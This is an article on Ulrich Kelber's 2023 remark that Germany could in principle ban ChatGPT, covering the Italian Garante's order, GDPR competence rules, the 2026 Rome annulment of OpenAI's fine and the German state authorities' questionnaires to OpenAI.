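# Ulrich Kelber's 2023 remarks on a possible ChatGPT ban in Germany

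## What Kelber's office said in April 2023, and the Italian order that prompted it

Ulrich Kelber was Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) until 2024. On 3 April 2023, the business newspaper Handelsblatt published a remark from his office about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released four months earlier. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and Kelber's office said that such a step was possible in principle in Germany too. News outlets in several countries reported that Germany might block ChatGPT, but no German authority did.

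Both the Italian order and the German remark rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It binds the "controller", the company or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for the processing, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. It must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate, and let people object to the processing and have their data corrected or erased. These duties can apply to companies outside Europe. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later ruled on the Italian case, explained that the GDPR applies whenever the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union, even free of charge.

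The GDPR is enforced by supervisory authorities, which are independent public bodies that ministers cannot instruct. They can question a company, order changes, impose fines and, under Article 58(2)(f), ban it from processing data temporarily or permanently. Most EU countries have one such authority, but Germany has a federal commissioner and separate state authorities. The state authorities generally oversee private companies, as they noted in a press release (Landesdatenschutzbehörden, 2025).

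### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. OpenAI confirmed that names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards might also have been visible to strangers. This account comes from *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. Reuters reported, in a story carried by VOA, that the payment details were exposed for nine hours, citing an e-mail from OpenAI to an affected customer.

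Press reports of the leak led the Garante to open an inquiry, and on 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued order no. 112. Stanzione acted alone, under an urgency rule that requires the full board to ratify such an order afterwards, which it did on 8 April. An English translation of the order, the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), lists four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
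- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and training its algorithms on them.
- ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI's own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked a user's age, and children could receive answers unsuitable for them.

The leak is not on that list. *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the Garante's press release of the following day, mentions it first, and the leak explains why the authority was looking at ChatGPT at all. But in the order, the Garante objected to how OpenAI had built the service and ran it every day. Germans were using the same chatbot under the same regulation, so it is hard to see how a German data protection office could have answered that an Italian-style order was impossible.

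The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and covered the data of everyone in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done, and the Garante warned in its press release of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Neither the order nor the press release required internet providers to block anything. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, 2023). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). The Garante had made the decision, not the government, and the same confusion arose in Germany a few weeks later.

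OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke with the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the company asked the board to revoke the order in letters of 6 and 7 April. In order no. 114, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the board instead promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met seven demands, and added two more with later deadlines. The table lists these demands alongside what OpenAI reported back, as the Garante summarised it in the 2024 decision.

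| Demand | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining the use of personal data in training, for users and non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training |
| A tool for objecting to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Gave European users a form for objection and erasure |
| A tool for correcting false personal data in answers, or erasing the data where correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Was still researching correction; took requests by form or e-mail |
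| A link to the notice that people see before they register | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Consent or legitimate interest, in place of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| An opt-out for users, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| An age gate that excludes minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Refused accounts to under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
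| A plan for real age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Proposed options in May; picked an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September |
| An information campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran an interview and newspaper notices on 15 May |

OpenAI did not fully meet the wording of two of the first seven points. It had no working way to correct what ChatGPT said about a person. Its age gate also let teenagers in if they said a parent agreed, whereas the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release on the new order, had referred to users declaring that they were over 18. The Garante still accepted the package and publicly acknowledged "the steps forward made by OpenAI". ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service returned on the evening of 28 April, four weeks after it had disappeared.

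The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return to Italy. By 18 May the Garante had complained that OpenAI launched the information campaign without first agreeing its content. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, but the Rome court annulled the fine in 2026.

### The remark in Handelsblatt

The Handelsblatt remark came on a Monday, three days after OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Reuters quoted it as "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany." Reuters added that the matter would fall under state jurisdiction, that Germany had asked Italy for further information on its ban, and that Kelber had outlined no plans for a German one. Yeni Şafak's *Germany may consider blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023) has "a similar procedure" instead of "such action", presumably because the two outlets used different translations of the same German sentence.

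It is less clear who said this. Reuters and the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak both attributed the words to Kelber. The Russian broadcaster RT, in *Germany could ban ChatGPT* (2023), attributed them to a spokeswoman for Kelber, and the website Vietnam Insiders to "a representative". RT and Vietnam Insiders are the weaker sources, but an editor shortening a story is more likely to drop a spokeswoman than to invent one, so she may well have been the speaker. The difference matters little, since a spokeswoman answering a newspaper's question gives the office's position.

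The office said only that the states had the legal power to impose a ban and that Germany was gathering information. It gave no view on whether ChatGPT broke the law. The request to Italy was not a strong sign that a ban was likely, because the French and Irish authorities had also contacted the Garante. The Swedish authority had not, and it told reporters that it had no plans for a ban.

Editors went further than Kelber's office had. PYMNTS's *Data regulator says Germany may block ChatGPT* (2023) opened by saying that Germany "may consider blocking" the chatbot, though nobody in the office had mentioned such a deliberation. iTnews Asia's *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief* added a condition to the headline that is missing from the quotation. The English word "could" was partly responsible for the confusion, since it can mean that someone has a power or that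 they may be about to use it. The word "Germany" was also misleading, because the office had just said that the decision belonged to the states. Most of these articles included the caveats further down. By 15 April, however, *EU* (2023), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, reported that "various EU member states" were deliberating on whether to ban certain chatbots.

Members of the far-right party AfD in the German parliament, the Bundestag, asked the federal government whether, when, why and for how long it planned to block ChatGPT, and whether it had a legal basis for acting as "the Italian government" had. The government replied in writing in June, in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (Bundesregierung, 2023), that any measure against OpenAI was a matter for the independent supervisory authorities, and it named no plan of its own.

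Those authorities had begun work by then. On 14 April, Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI) confirmed in *ChatGPT* (2023) that the chatbot was a matter for the states. Ten days later, AFP's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the state authorities had drawn up a questionnaire for OpenAI.

### Kelber's fuller view

The BfDI's nine-page *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023) is a better guide to what Kelber thought of systems like ChatGPT than one sentence in a newspaper. It is a written statement dated 22 May 2023 for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital affairs committee on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media. Kelber declined seven of the committee's 18 questions as outside his office's remit. In his answers to the rest, he names neither OpenAI nor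 Italy and does not call for a ban on any chatbot.

Kelber started from the position that the GDPR already covers AI. Its principles apply as soon as anyone processes personal data to develop, train or use any AI system, including foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. An office worker who pastes a customer's details into a chatbot therefore needs a legal basis, and Kelber wanted employers to train their staff accordingly.

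Kelber saw gaps that the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, could fill. He wanted developers to have to disclose the sources of their training data and how they had filtered them. His argument went beyond privacy, because the choice of data colours a model's "world view" and nobody can judge whether a system is suitable without knowing what went into it. He also wanted clear rules on responsibility, backed by sanctions. People often deal with a company that did not train the model it uses. Kelber warned that unless that company can carry out a request for access or erasure, they might have to pursue every present and future operator of the same model.

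Kelber shared the Garante's concern about children but favored a different remedy. He said that minors' personal data should in principle stay out of generative AI systems, and that developers should filter their training data and show credibly how they had kept minors' data out. For young users, he preferred built-in limits, like a search engine's safe-search setting, together with teaching at school and at home. He considered it unacceptable to require users to identify themselves, because that would make anonymous use practically impossible.

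Italy, by contrast, had demanded an age verification system six weeks earlier. How far this conflicts with Kelber's position depends on the method. Asking users to type in their date of birth does not identify them. Of the three methods OpenAI chose for Italy in September, two required an identity document, which is close to what Kelber had rejected, and the third estimated age from a selfie. Yoti was to run the checks without passing any data to OpenAI, so users would have stayed anonymous to OpenAI but not to Yoti.

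The committee also asked about the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Kelber welcomed the debate the letter had started and supported its demands for robust regulation, competent authorities, transparency and liability for harm. But he doubted that a six-month moratorium would achieve much without coordinated work on its goals. He also rejected the letter's concern that AI systems cannot be reliably controlled, writing that they certainly can be with suitable regulation and oversight. This answers a somewhat different worry. The signatories feared that developers themselves could not understand or predict what they were building, and Kelber expressed confidence in law and supervision without giving a technical reason to think otherwise.

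Kelber showed the same confidence in the BfDI's *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, the office's activity report for 2023. He noted that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, which left every European authority responsible for ChatGPT on its own territory. He recounted the Italian order without criticising it or recommending that Germany copy it, and backed the joint European taskforce that followed. Kelber's staff had also helped draft a resolution on generative AI that the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of more than 130 data protection authorities, adopted in October 2023. The Assembly asked for a suitable legal basis at every stage of a system's life.

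In April 2023 Kelber's office, the BfDI, had pointed to the states as the responsible authorities. In the activity report, Kelber warned against splitting AI supervision among many authorities and offered the BfDI as the national supervisor under the coming AI Act. Each data protection authority would remain responsible for data protection in AI within its own area.

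## What a ban would have been in law, and who could have ordered it

For a German authority to ban ChatGPT, the GDPR must apply to OpenAI and allow such an order, and the authority must be competent to issue it. There must also be a breach or an urgent danger, and a ban must be proportionate. When Kelber's office called a ban "possible in principle", it was speaking only about the law and the division of powers, which were fairly clear in April 2023. The German authorities had not yet sent OpenAI the questions whose answers might have shown whether it was breaking the law.

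Few people doubted that the GDPR applied. In its June 2023 answer, Germany's federal government confirmed that OpenAI's processing fell under both the GDPR and the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). OpenAI disputed when the GDPR began to apply to it more than whether it applied. It told the Garante that the regulation had not covered its early collection of training data, and later disputed in court that the GDPR had bound it since ChatGPT's launch. The starting date matters more for a fine, which punishes past conduct, than for a ban, which concerns future conduct.

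### What the order would have said

A ban would have been an order to OpenAI under Article 58(2)(f) GDPR to stop processing personal data. To block a website, a state has to give orders to internet providers instead. The two can look the same to users, because a chatbot can hardly run without personal data, and even logging in requires an e-mail address. But the Italian order, read literally, went further than OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy, because it also protected people who had never used ChatGPT but whom it could still describe to a user in Paris.

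A company can pay a fine and carry on as before unless the authority also orders it to change. Article 58(2)(d) allows an authority to order a company to bring its processing into line with the law. The Garante relied on this provision for the conditions it set OpenAI in April 2023.

The Garante called its ban urgent but did not use the GDPR's urgency procedure, Article 66. That article is meant for cases where another country's authority would normally take the lead. It lets an authority adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months if it sees an urgent need to protect people there. No authority had the lead over OpenAI in March 2023, so the Garante did not need this exception and could rely on Article 58(2)(f) together with Italy's own urgency rule.

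In January 2025 the Garante issued a ban against the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, the same kind of order that OpenAI had received. A March 2026 commentary, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, describes the ban as continuing and the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

Berlin's data protection commissioner took a different route in June 2025 and reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The report was not a processing ban, because it did not oblige DeepSeek to do anything. Apple and Google had to decide whether to remove the app, and removal would have stopped new downloads without closing the website. OpenAI complied with the Italian order within a day, although it had no recognised establishment in the EU. But when a company does not cooperate, an authority may get further by approaching the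 app stores, which have European business to protect.

### Why Kelber could not have signed it

Kelber's office supervises federal public bodies, but the only companies it is responsible for are telecommunications and postal companies (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*). Under Section 40 of the BDSG, the authorities of the 16 states supervise other companies.

State ministers could not have ordered a ban either. In June 2024 Oliver Stirböck, a liberal member of Hesse's parliament, asked the state government how it assessed OpenAI's replies to Hesse's data protection commissioner and what sanctions it planned. The interior minister, Roman Poseck, replied in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2024) that only the commissioner checks companies' compliance, stops unlawful processing and imposes sanctions. The government has no power to examine companies or instruct the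 commissioner. The federal government had given the same answer to the AfD a year earlier, adding only that other authorities, which it did not name, might act within their own remits.

No single authority could have banned ChatGPT throughout Germany. OpenAI had no German office that would have made one state responsible for the whole country, and an order from Hesse's commissioner would have protected only people in Hesse. The Data Protection Conference (DSK), in which the federal and state authorities coordinate their positions, could not have helped much, because its decisions do not bind its members. A nationwide ban would have required matching orders from all 16 states, unless OpenAI chose to leave the whole country rather than sort its users by state.

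Both levels of government now want to change this system, but in different directions. In July 2026, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, adopted the *Entwurf ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026). The bill would keep supervision with the states but let the DSK make majority decisions that bind its members, for example on how to assess a new technology. With that power, the DSK could perhaps have settled in 2023 whether the German authorities considered ChatGPT lawful, but a state authority would still have had to issue any ban.

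The federal government replied in August that parts of the bill might conflict with the authorities' independence and with the constitutional limits on mixing federal and state administration. On 2 December 2026 the cabinet adopted key points of its own. They would move the supervision of business "as completely as possible" to the federal commissioner and leave the states with their own public bodies and non-commercial organisations such as clubs. The Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* (2026) presents the plan as a relief for companies. The government apparently does not intend to ask for the Bundesrat's consent, according to Dachwitz's *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (2026). In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026), the state authorities say they prefer the Bundesrat's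 proposals.

The two-page key points are not yet law, so the states are still responsible for companies, as they were in 2023. The federal and state governments have agreed to complete a reform by the end of 2027.

### Whether a ban would have been proportionate

An authority can impose a temporary ban before it finishes an investigation. The Garante sent OpenAI its first questions on 4 April 2023, five days after the ban, and received the answers on 19 May. The German authorities chose to ask first, which is slower but reduces the risk of shutting down a service over a misunderstanding.

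Even when an authority finds a breach, it is not allowed to impose a harsher measure than the purpose requires. The best argument for a ban is that within weeks of Italy's, OpenAI made most of the changes the Garante had demanded. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the Garante with forcing these changes and doubts that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. They came much faster than the fine, which was imposed 19 months after the ban and later overturned in court.

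The Italian result is a weaker argument for adding a German ban. OpenAI offered its new form for objections and erasure to users across Europe, so Germans benefited from the Italian order without losing access to ChatGPT. To be worthwhile by the end of April 2023, a German ban would have had to achieve something the Italian one had not.

There were also milder options. Under Article 58(2)(d), an authority can set a deadline for compliance and leave the service running, so that people who use it for work or study don't lose access because of the company's mistakes. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have moved as quickly without losing the Italian market. Later Irish cases suggest that pressure can work without a shutdown. In June 2024, after intensive talks with the Irish authority, Meta paused its plans to train language models on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. Two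 months later, the same authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to end the practice permanently. But both companies had their European headquarters in Ireland, and the authority was stopping a particular use of data, whereas the Garante's objections in 2023 covered nearly everything about how ChatGPT worked.

Another drawback of national bans is that companies cannot tell what a common regulation requires when one country's authority bans a product and those in neighbouring countries only investigate it. Germany has 16 state authorities, so it could have had the same problem within its borders.

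### How the power to act moved to Ireland

Under Article 55 GDPR, each supervisory authority is competent in its own country. Under the "one-stop-shop" rule in Article 56, if a company has an establishment in the EU and its processing affects people in several countries, the authority where it has its main or only establishment takes the lead. The company then deals mainly with that authority, which has to involve the others in its decisions.

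OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority was free to act (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data leak and six days before the Italian ban. But registering a company is not enough to create an establishment under the GDPR, which requires real activity through stable arrangements. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains this distinction. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. So when Handelsblatt published the remark from Kelber's office, the Irish company was registered, but the German states were still competent.

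From February 2024 the position was different, and a German state authority that wanted to stop ChatGPT would have needed one of three exceptions:

- The matter concerns only an establishment in the authority's own country, or substantially affects people only there (Article 56(2)).
- People's rights need urgent protection, which allows provisional measures (Article 66).
- The lead authority decides not to handle the case.

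The local exception hardly fits a chatbot that works the same way in every country. The urgency procedure in Article 66 is more plausible, but an order under it expires and is harder to justify the longer a service has been running.

### The Italian fine and the Rome judgment

The change of competence cost the Garante its case. It had opened formal sanction proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, less than three weeks before Ireland took the lead, and it continued with them. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had:

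- failed to notify it of the data leak of March 2023;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began to process personal data;
- published an unclear privacy policy;
- set up no system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out the information campaign that the Garante had demanded in April 2023.

OpenAI contested these points. On transparency, for example, the Garante objected that the policy listed the purposes of processing without linking each one to particular kinds of data. OpenAI replied that it had explained its work in more than 170 posts, papers and articles since 2016. It also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, and that it had agreed to the Garante's demands on this voluntarily. Chiara (2025) recounts that the Garante found OpenAI's revised plans for the campaign disappointing too, and unlikely to reach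 their audience.

According to a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, this was the only final decision any European authority had taken on the launch of a generative AI service. The commentary calls the findings difficult to contest but questions the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million fine against Clearview AI, a company known for mass biometric surveillance.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full sum. It annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Judge Damiana Colla examined only the first ground, that the Garante had lost its competence when Ireland became the lead authority.

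The dispute depended on Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which the EU's supervisory authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. The regulation does not specify what happens when a company establishes itself in the EU while a case is pending. Under the Opinion, the company benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the case goes to the new lead authority. However, a passage on the Opinion's scope describes the problem as "mainly" concerning continuing infringements.

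The Garante read this as a limit. It sent Ireland the material on breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It argued that the authority that was competent when a breach happened should remain competent to punish it. OpenAI read the Opinion as covering every case without a final decision, whatever the type of breach.

The Tribunale di Roma sided with OpenAI. It reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the Opinion mentioned continuing breaches because a company is more likely to move while a long infringement is under way. A final decision also gives a clear date after which competence no longer changes. Under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before knowing whether the authority could examine it, and one case could be split between two countries. The Garante had also invoked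 the principle that new law does not apply to past acts, but the court answered that only the facts had changed, not the law.

These are reasonable arguments for a simple rule. The court also noted that other authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland, but this is weaker support, because those authorities may also have been wrong or may have wanted to avoid the work. The Opinion is also only guidance, as the court acknowledged. The court considered the exceptions for local cases, urgent measures and a lead authority that declines to act, and found that none applied. It split the legal costs, partly because the questions were new.

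Nothing in the judgment suggests that the Garante exceeded its powers in spring 2023, or that a German state authority would have done so with a similar order. The court called the opening of the sanction proceedings in January 2024 legitimate, but faulted the Garante for not handing them over afterwards. It did not clear OpenAI, since it left the other nine grounds undecided, including those on the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks.

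In June 2026, PPC Land noted that the Garante could still challenge the judgment before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. In March, the Garante had been unable to say whether it would appeal, because the court had not yet published the reasons for its judgment. No appeal has been widely reported since.

### A gap before February 2024

It is not certain that the Irish authority can now take up the case the Italian authority had to drop. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects the alleged breaches to go to the Irish authority and says the case file "merely changes hands". In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga doubt that a lead authority has any power to punish a breach that ended before the company had an establishment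 in its country, because the authority's competence depends on that establishment.

The data leak is the clearest example. OpenAI had 72 hours to report it, and the deadline passed on 23 March 2023, a day before the company founded its Irish subsidiary. Italy may no longer punish the failure to report under the court's reasoning, and Ireland never could under Christakis and Monga's. The same would apply to other completed breaches from the launch period, including any that affected people in Germany.

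The GDPR's wording gives some support to their objection. The regulation defines "cross-border processing", the kind for which a lead authority is responsible, as processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union. OpenAI had no establishment there when ChatGPT launched. The Tribunale di Roma quoted this definition but did not explain how it could cover the months before February 2024. It also praised the EDPB's rule for reducing the risk that no authority considers itself responsible, which is the result Christakis and Monga fear. ADVANT Nctm does not address this objection. The question is open, and Christakis and Monga suggest it may need to go to the Court of Justice of the EU.

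They use DeepSeek as an example. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, and since it has no EU establishment, none of them is the lead authority. If DeepSeek opened a recognised subsidiary in one EU country a month before the first fine, then under the Rome court's rule these authorities would lose every pending case to a new lead authority. That authority might be unable to punish conduct that had ended before the subsidiary existed.

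## What the German authorities asked OpenAI, and what came of it

Alexander Roßnagel, Hesse's data protection commissioner, opened an inquiry into ChatGPT on 13 April 2023, ten days after the remark from Kelber's office. He was coordinating it with the other German authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert (2023), a website that tracks technology regulation. The authorities worked together through the Data Protection Conference's (DSK) AI taskforce, led by Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate.

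The taskforce drafted a single list of questions. Only the state authorities had power over OpenAI, so each participating authority sent the list in its own letter. Besides Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, the participants included Schleswig-Holstein, whose commissioner, Marit Hansen, also chaired the DSK that year.

Kugelmann was blunter than Kelber's office had been. According to The Decoder, he told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that any use of personal data to train AI needs a legal basis, and that without one ChatGPT would face a ban. The authorities did not yet know whether OpenAI had a legal basis. Unlike Kelber, Kugelmann headed an authority that could have ordered a ban, at least for Rhineland-Palatinate. Lutz Hasse, the commissioner of Thuringia, declined to speculate. He wrote in his authority's press release that the rule of law required the authorities to collect the facts first,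 including where OpenAI got its data and whether it passed it on to third parties with commercial interests.

### The April questionnaire

Schleswig-Holstein's authority, the ULD, published the questionnaire on 19 April after somebody requested it under freedom of information law. DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein* (2023) summarises it. The questions concerned four activities: collecting personal data from public sources, training on them, storing them, and processing the data of ChatGPT's users. There were about 40 questions in eight areas:

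- the GDPR's general principles, including how long OpenAI stores personal data;
- the legal basis for the processing;
- people's rights over their data, and what OpenAI tells them;
- data security, and whether OpenAI had built data protection into the product and its default settings;
- the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing;
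- the protection of children and young people;
- transfers of data outside the EU;
- use of the data by other services or companies.

OpenAI would have had to give a legal basis for each of the four activities separately. Training on web pages was difficult to justify because most people whose names appear on the web have never given OpenAI their consent or signed a contract with it, which leaves legitimate interest as the basis. To rely on that, OpenAI had to say what its interest was, show that it needed personal data to pursue it, and explain why the rights of the people concerned did not outweigh it. OpenAI could easily name legitimate interest as its basis, as it did in Italy that same month for training on users' data, but the authorities needed to see how it weighed that interest against people's rights.

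Hansen told AFP that the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out an impact assessment and had the risks under control. A good answer would have included a document from before ChatGPT's launch that described the data processing, judged whether it was necessary, and set out the risks and the measures against them. An assessment written after the Italian ban could have improved the service, but OpenAI would still have failed to write one in time.

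Correction and erasure were harder, for technical reasons that Roßnagel's office, the HBDI, explained in its activity report for 2023, *Zweiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2024). A language model has no record of a person that a clerk could find and change, as in an ordinary database. It calculates which word is likely to come next, so that in a text about classical music "Ludwig" leads to "van" and then to "Beethoven", although the full name is not stored anywhere as such. Training changes a huge number of connections in the model, and a developer can hardly reverse the effect of one sentence. A complaint form was therefore not enough, and OpenAI had to show that ChatGPT stopped repeating a false claim after the person had complained. OpenAI told the Garante that spring that it was still researching how to correct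 answers.

Hesse asked what age limit OpenAI had set, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Hessian Data Protection Authority order requesting OpenAI ChatGPT's information* (2023). An enforced age limit would have addressed only part of the authorities' concern, because Hansen was also worried about how OpenAI handled minors' data. A child who has never used ChatGPT can still appear in its training data, for example in a local newspaper's report on a school sports day. A full answer would have explained how OpenAI looked for such data and what it did with any it found.

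### OpenAI's replies and the second round

The authorities gave OpenAI until 11 June, and it answered in the summer. Far less is known about its answers than about the questions. In its activity report for 2023, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), ULD wrote only that the answers were not enough for a legal assessment but helped the authorities ask more detailed questions.

The authorities agreed on a second list, with 79 questions, in October. IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023) attributes it to Rhineland-Palatinate alone, probably because Kugelmann had developed it and announced his letter on 26 October. But Hesse had announced its own second letter two days earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the ULD described the list as joint.

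The second list gives some idea of what was missing from the first answers. The authorities now concentrated on "special categories" of data under Article 9 GDPR, such as information about a person's health, religion or political opinions. This was a weak point for any company that trains on web pages, because legitimate interest is not enough for such data. The company also needs an Article 9 exception, such as the person's explicit consent or the person having clearly made the information public. Neither of these applies when a newspaper reveals a politician's illness.

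The authorities also asked whether OpenAI recognised personal data as such, both in training and when people used ChatGPT. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Rheinland-Palatinate DPA second request to OpenAI on ChatGPT's personal data processing* (2023) lists this among the main points. The answer affects almost all the others, since a company can't filter out or specially protect data it doesn't recognise. The ULD was particularly interested in the measures OpenAI took during training, because that stage determines whether a model learns from personal or otherwise sensitive data. The authorities also asked again about access, correction and erasure, which the summer's answers had evidently not settled either.

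The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce also drew up a common questionnaire, which it annexed to its report of May 2024. Much like the DSK's list in Germany, the questionnaire allowed several European authorities to put the same questions to OpenAI, each in its own name. Both lists cover the legal basis for the processing and people's rights. The German authorities sent their first letters within a week of the taskforce's creation, without waiting for a European version.

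### What became of the inquiries

At the end of 2023, the inquiry in Hesse was still open. The HBDI wrote that some features of ChatGPT already called for further critical questions, but did not name them. Six weeks later, Ireland's authority became the lead authority for OpenAI.

In November 2023 the Cologne law firm Loschelder argued in *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* that the German inquiries would continue even if OpenAI established itself in Ireland, because they concerned the service's past and present. The firm expected the German authorities to keep jurisdiction alongside the Irish one wherever ChatGPT was offered in Germany. The Rome court that annulled the Italian fine in 2026 held instead that unfinished cases pass to the new lead authority. Its judgment does not bind German authorities, but the court applied a rule that they had helped to write as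 members of the EDPB.

It is not publicly known whether the German files went to Ireland. The Rome court mentioned that other authorities had handed over theirs, but these may not have included any German ones. In June 2024, Stirböck asked Hesse's government how Hesse's authority and its European counterparts were coordinating the supervision of OpenAI. According to the state parliament's record, the interior minister answered this and seven other questions together by describing the rules for state employees who use AI.

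The later activity reports do not clear this up. ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025), which covers 2024, has no chapter on OpenAI. The Hessian report for the same year, HBDI's *Dreiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Siebter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025), describes how the DSK replaced Kugelmann's taskforce with a permanent working group of lawyers and technical experts from all the German authorities. No German authority is known to have published a finding against OpenAI, announced that it had closed its inquiry, or confirmed that it had passed the file to Dublin. A handover seems most likely, since the EDPB's rule provides for one, but this is an inference.

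Even without the move to Ireland, a quick decision was unlikely. The HBDI admitted in its report for 2023 that enforcing data protection law against international technology companies was very difficult, and that it had achieved small successes at most with Facebook and Microsoft 365. The ULD dealt with 1,060 complaints in its own area that year and fined no one. Both offices spend much of their time on neighbours' cameras and misdirected patient files, and they were now trying to establish how an American company had trained a very complicated product.

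The authorities did make progress on the more general question of whether a finished language model contains personal data. If it does, the GDPR applies to everyone who runs the model or passes it on, as well as to the company that trained it. The ULD concluded in 2024 that a model trained on people's data generally still contains information about them, partly because researchers have extracted training data from such models. The DSK discussed the question at a meeting in Speyer under Roßnagel, who had by then become its chair. According to the HBDI, the discussion showed that in the great majority of cases one cannot rule out that personal data are being processed.

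The authorities also became more sceptical of alignment, meaning techniques that steer a model towards human goals and rules, as a possible remedy. In its report for 2023, the HBDI had suggested that alignment might at least keep a model from repeating unlawful content. A year later, the ULD wrote that such techniques could not reliably prevent a model from revealing personal data. Correction and erasure, which the authorities had asked OpenAI about twice, therefore remained a problem for the whole industry.

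### The guidance of May 2024

On 6 May 2024 the DSK published guidance on AI and data protection for companies and public bodies. The copy from LfD Niedersachsen, Lower Saxony's data protection authority, describes it as a guide to choosing, introducing and using AI applications. It focuses on large language models, but many of its points apply to other AI. The DSK did not present it as a complete list of requirements and expected to revise it as the technology changed. Hesse's government planned to use it in drafting model rules for its own staff's use of generative AI.

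This guidance was for OpenAI's customers, who have their own duties under the GDPR when they enter personal data into ChatGPT. It does not oblige OpenAI to change anything. An authority ruling on OpenAI would have had to establish how the company collected and used its data, hear its side, and issue a decision the company could challenge in court.

Advice to customers is a poor substitute for such a ruling, because customers often cannot find out what they need to know. The ULD acknowledged that often only the provider knows what data it trained a model on, what it optimised the model for, and how it works, yet the organisation using the model remains responsible for its own use. Even the authorities, which had legal powers to demand this information from OpenAI, could not reach a legal assessment after the first 40 or so questions, so a customer such as a dentist's practice is unlikely to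 do better by reading the terms of service.

In December 2024, answering questions from the Irish authority, the EDPB said that if a provider trained a model unlawfully, a customer's later use of it may be unlawful too. As the ULD summarised it, this depends on the individual case, unless the developer can prove that the model is effectively anonymous. A German company using ChatGPT therefore had a direct interest in the question that the German authorities had asked but not publicly answered.

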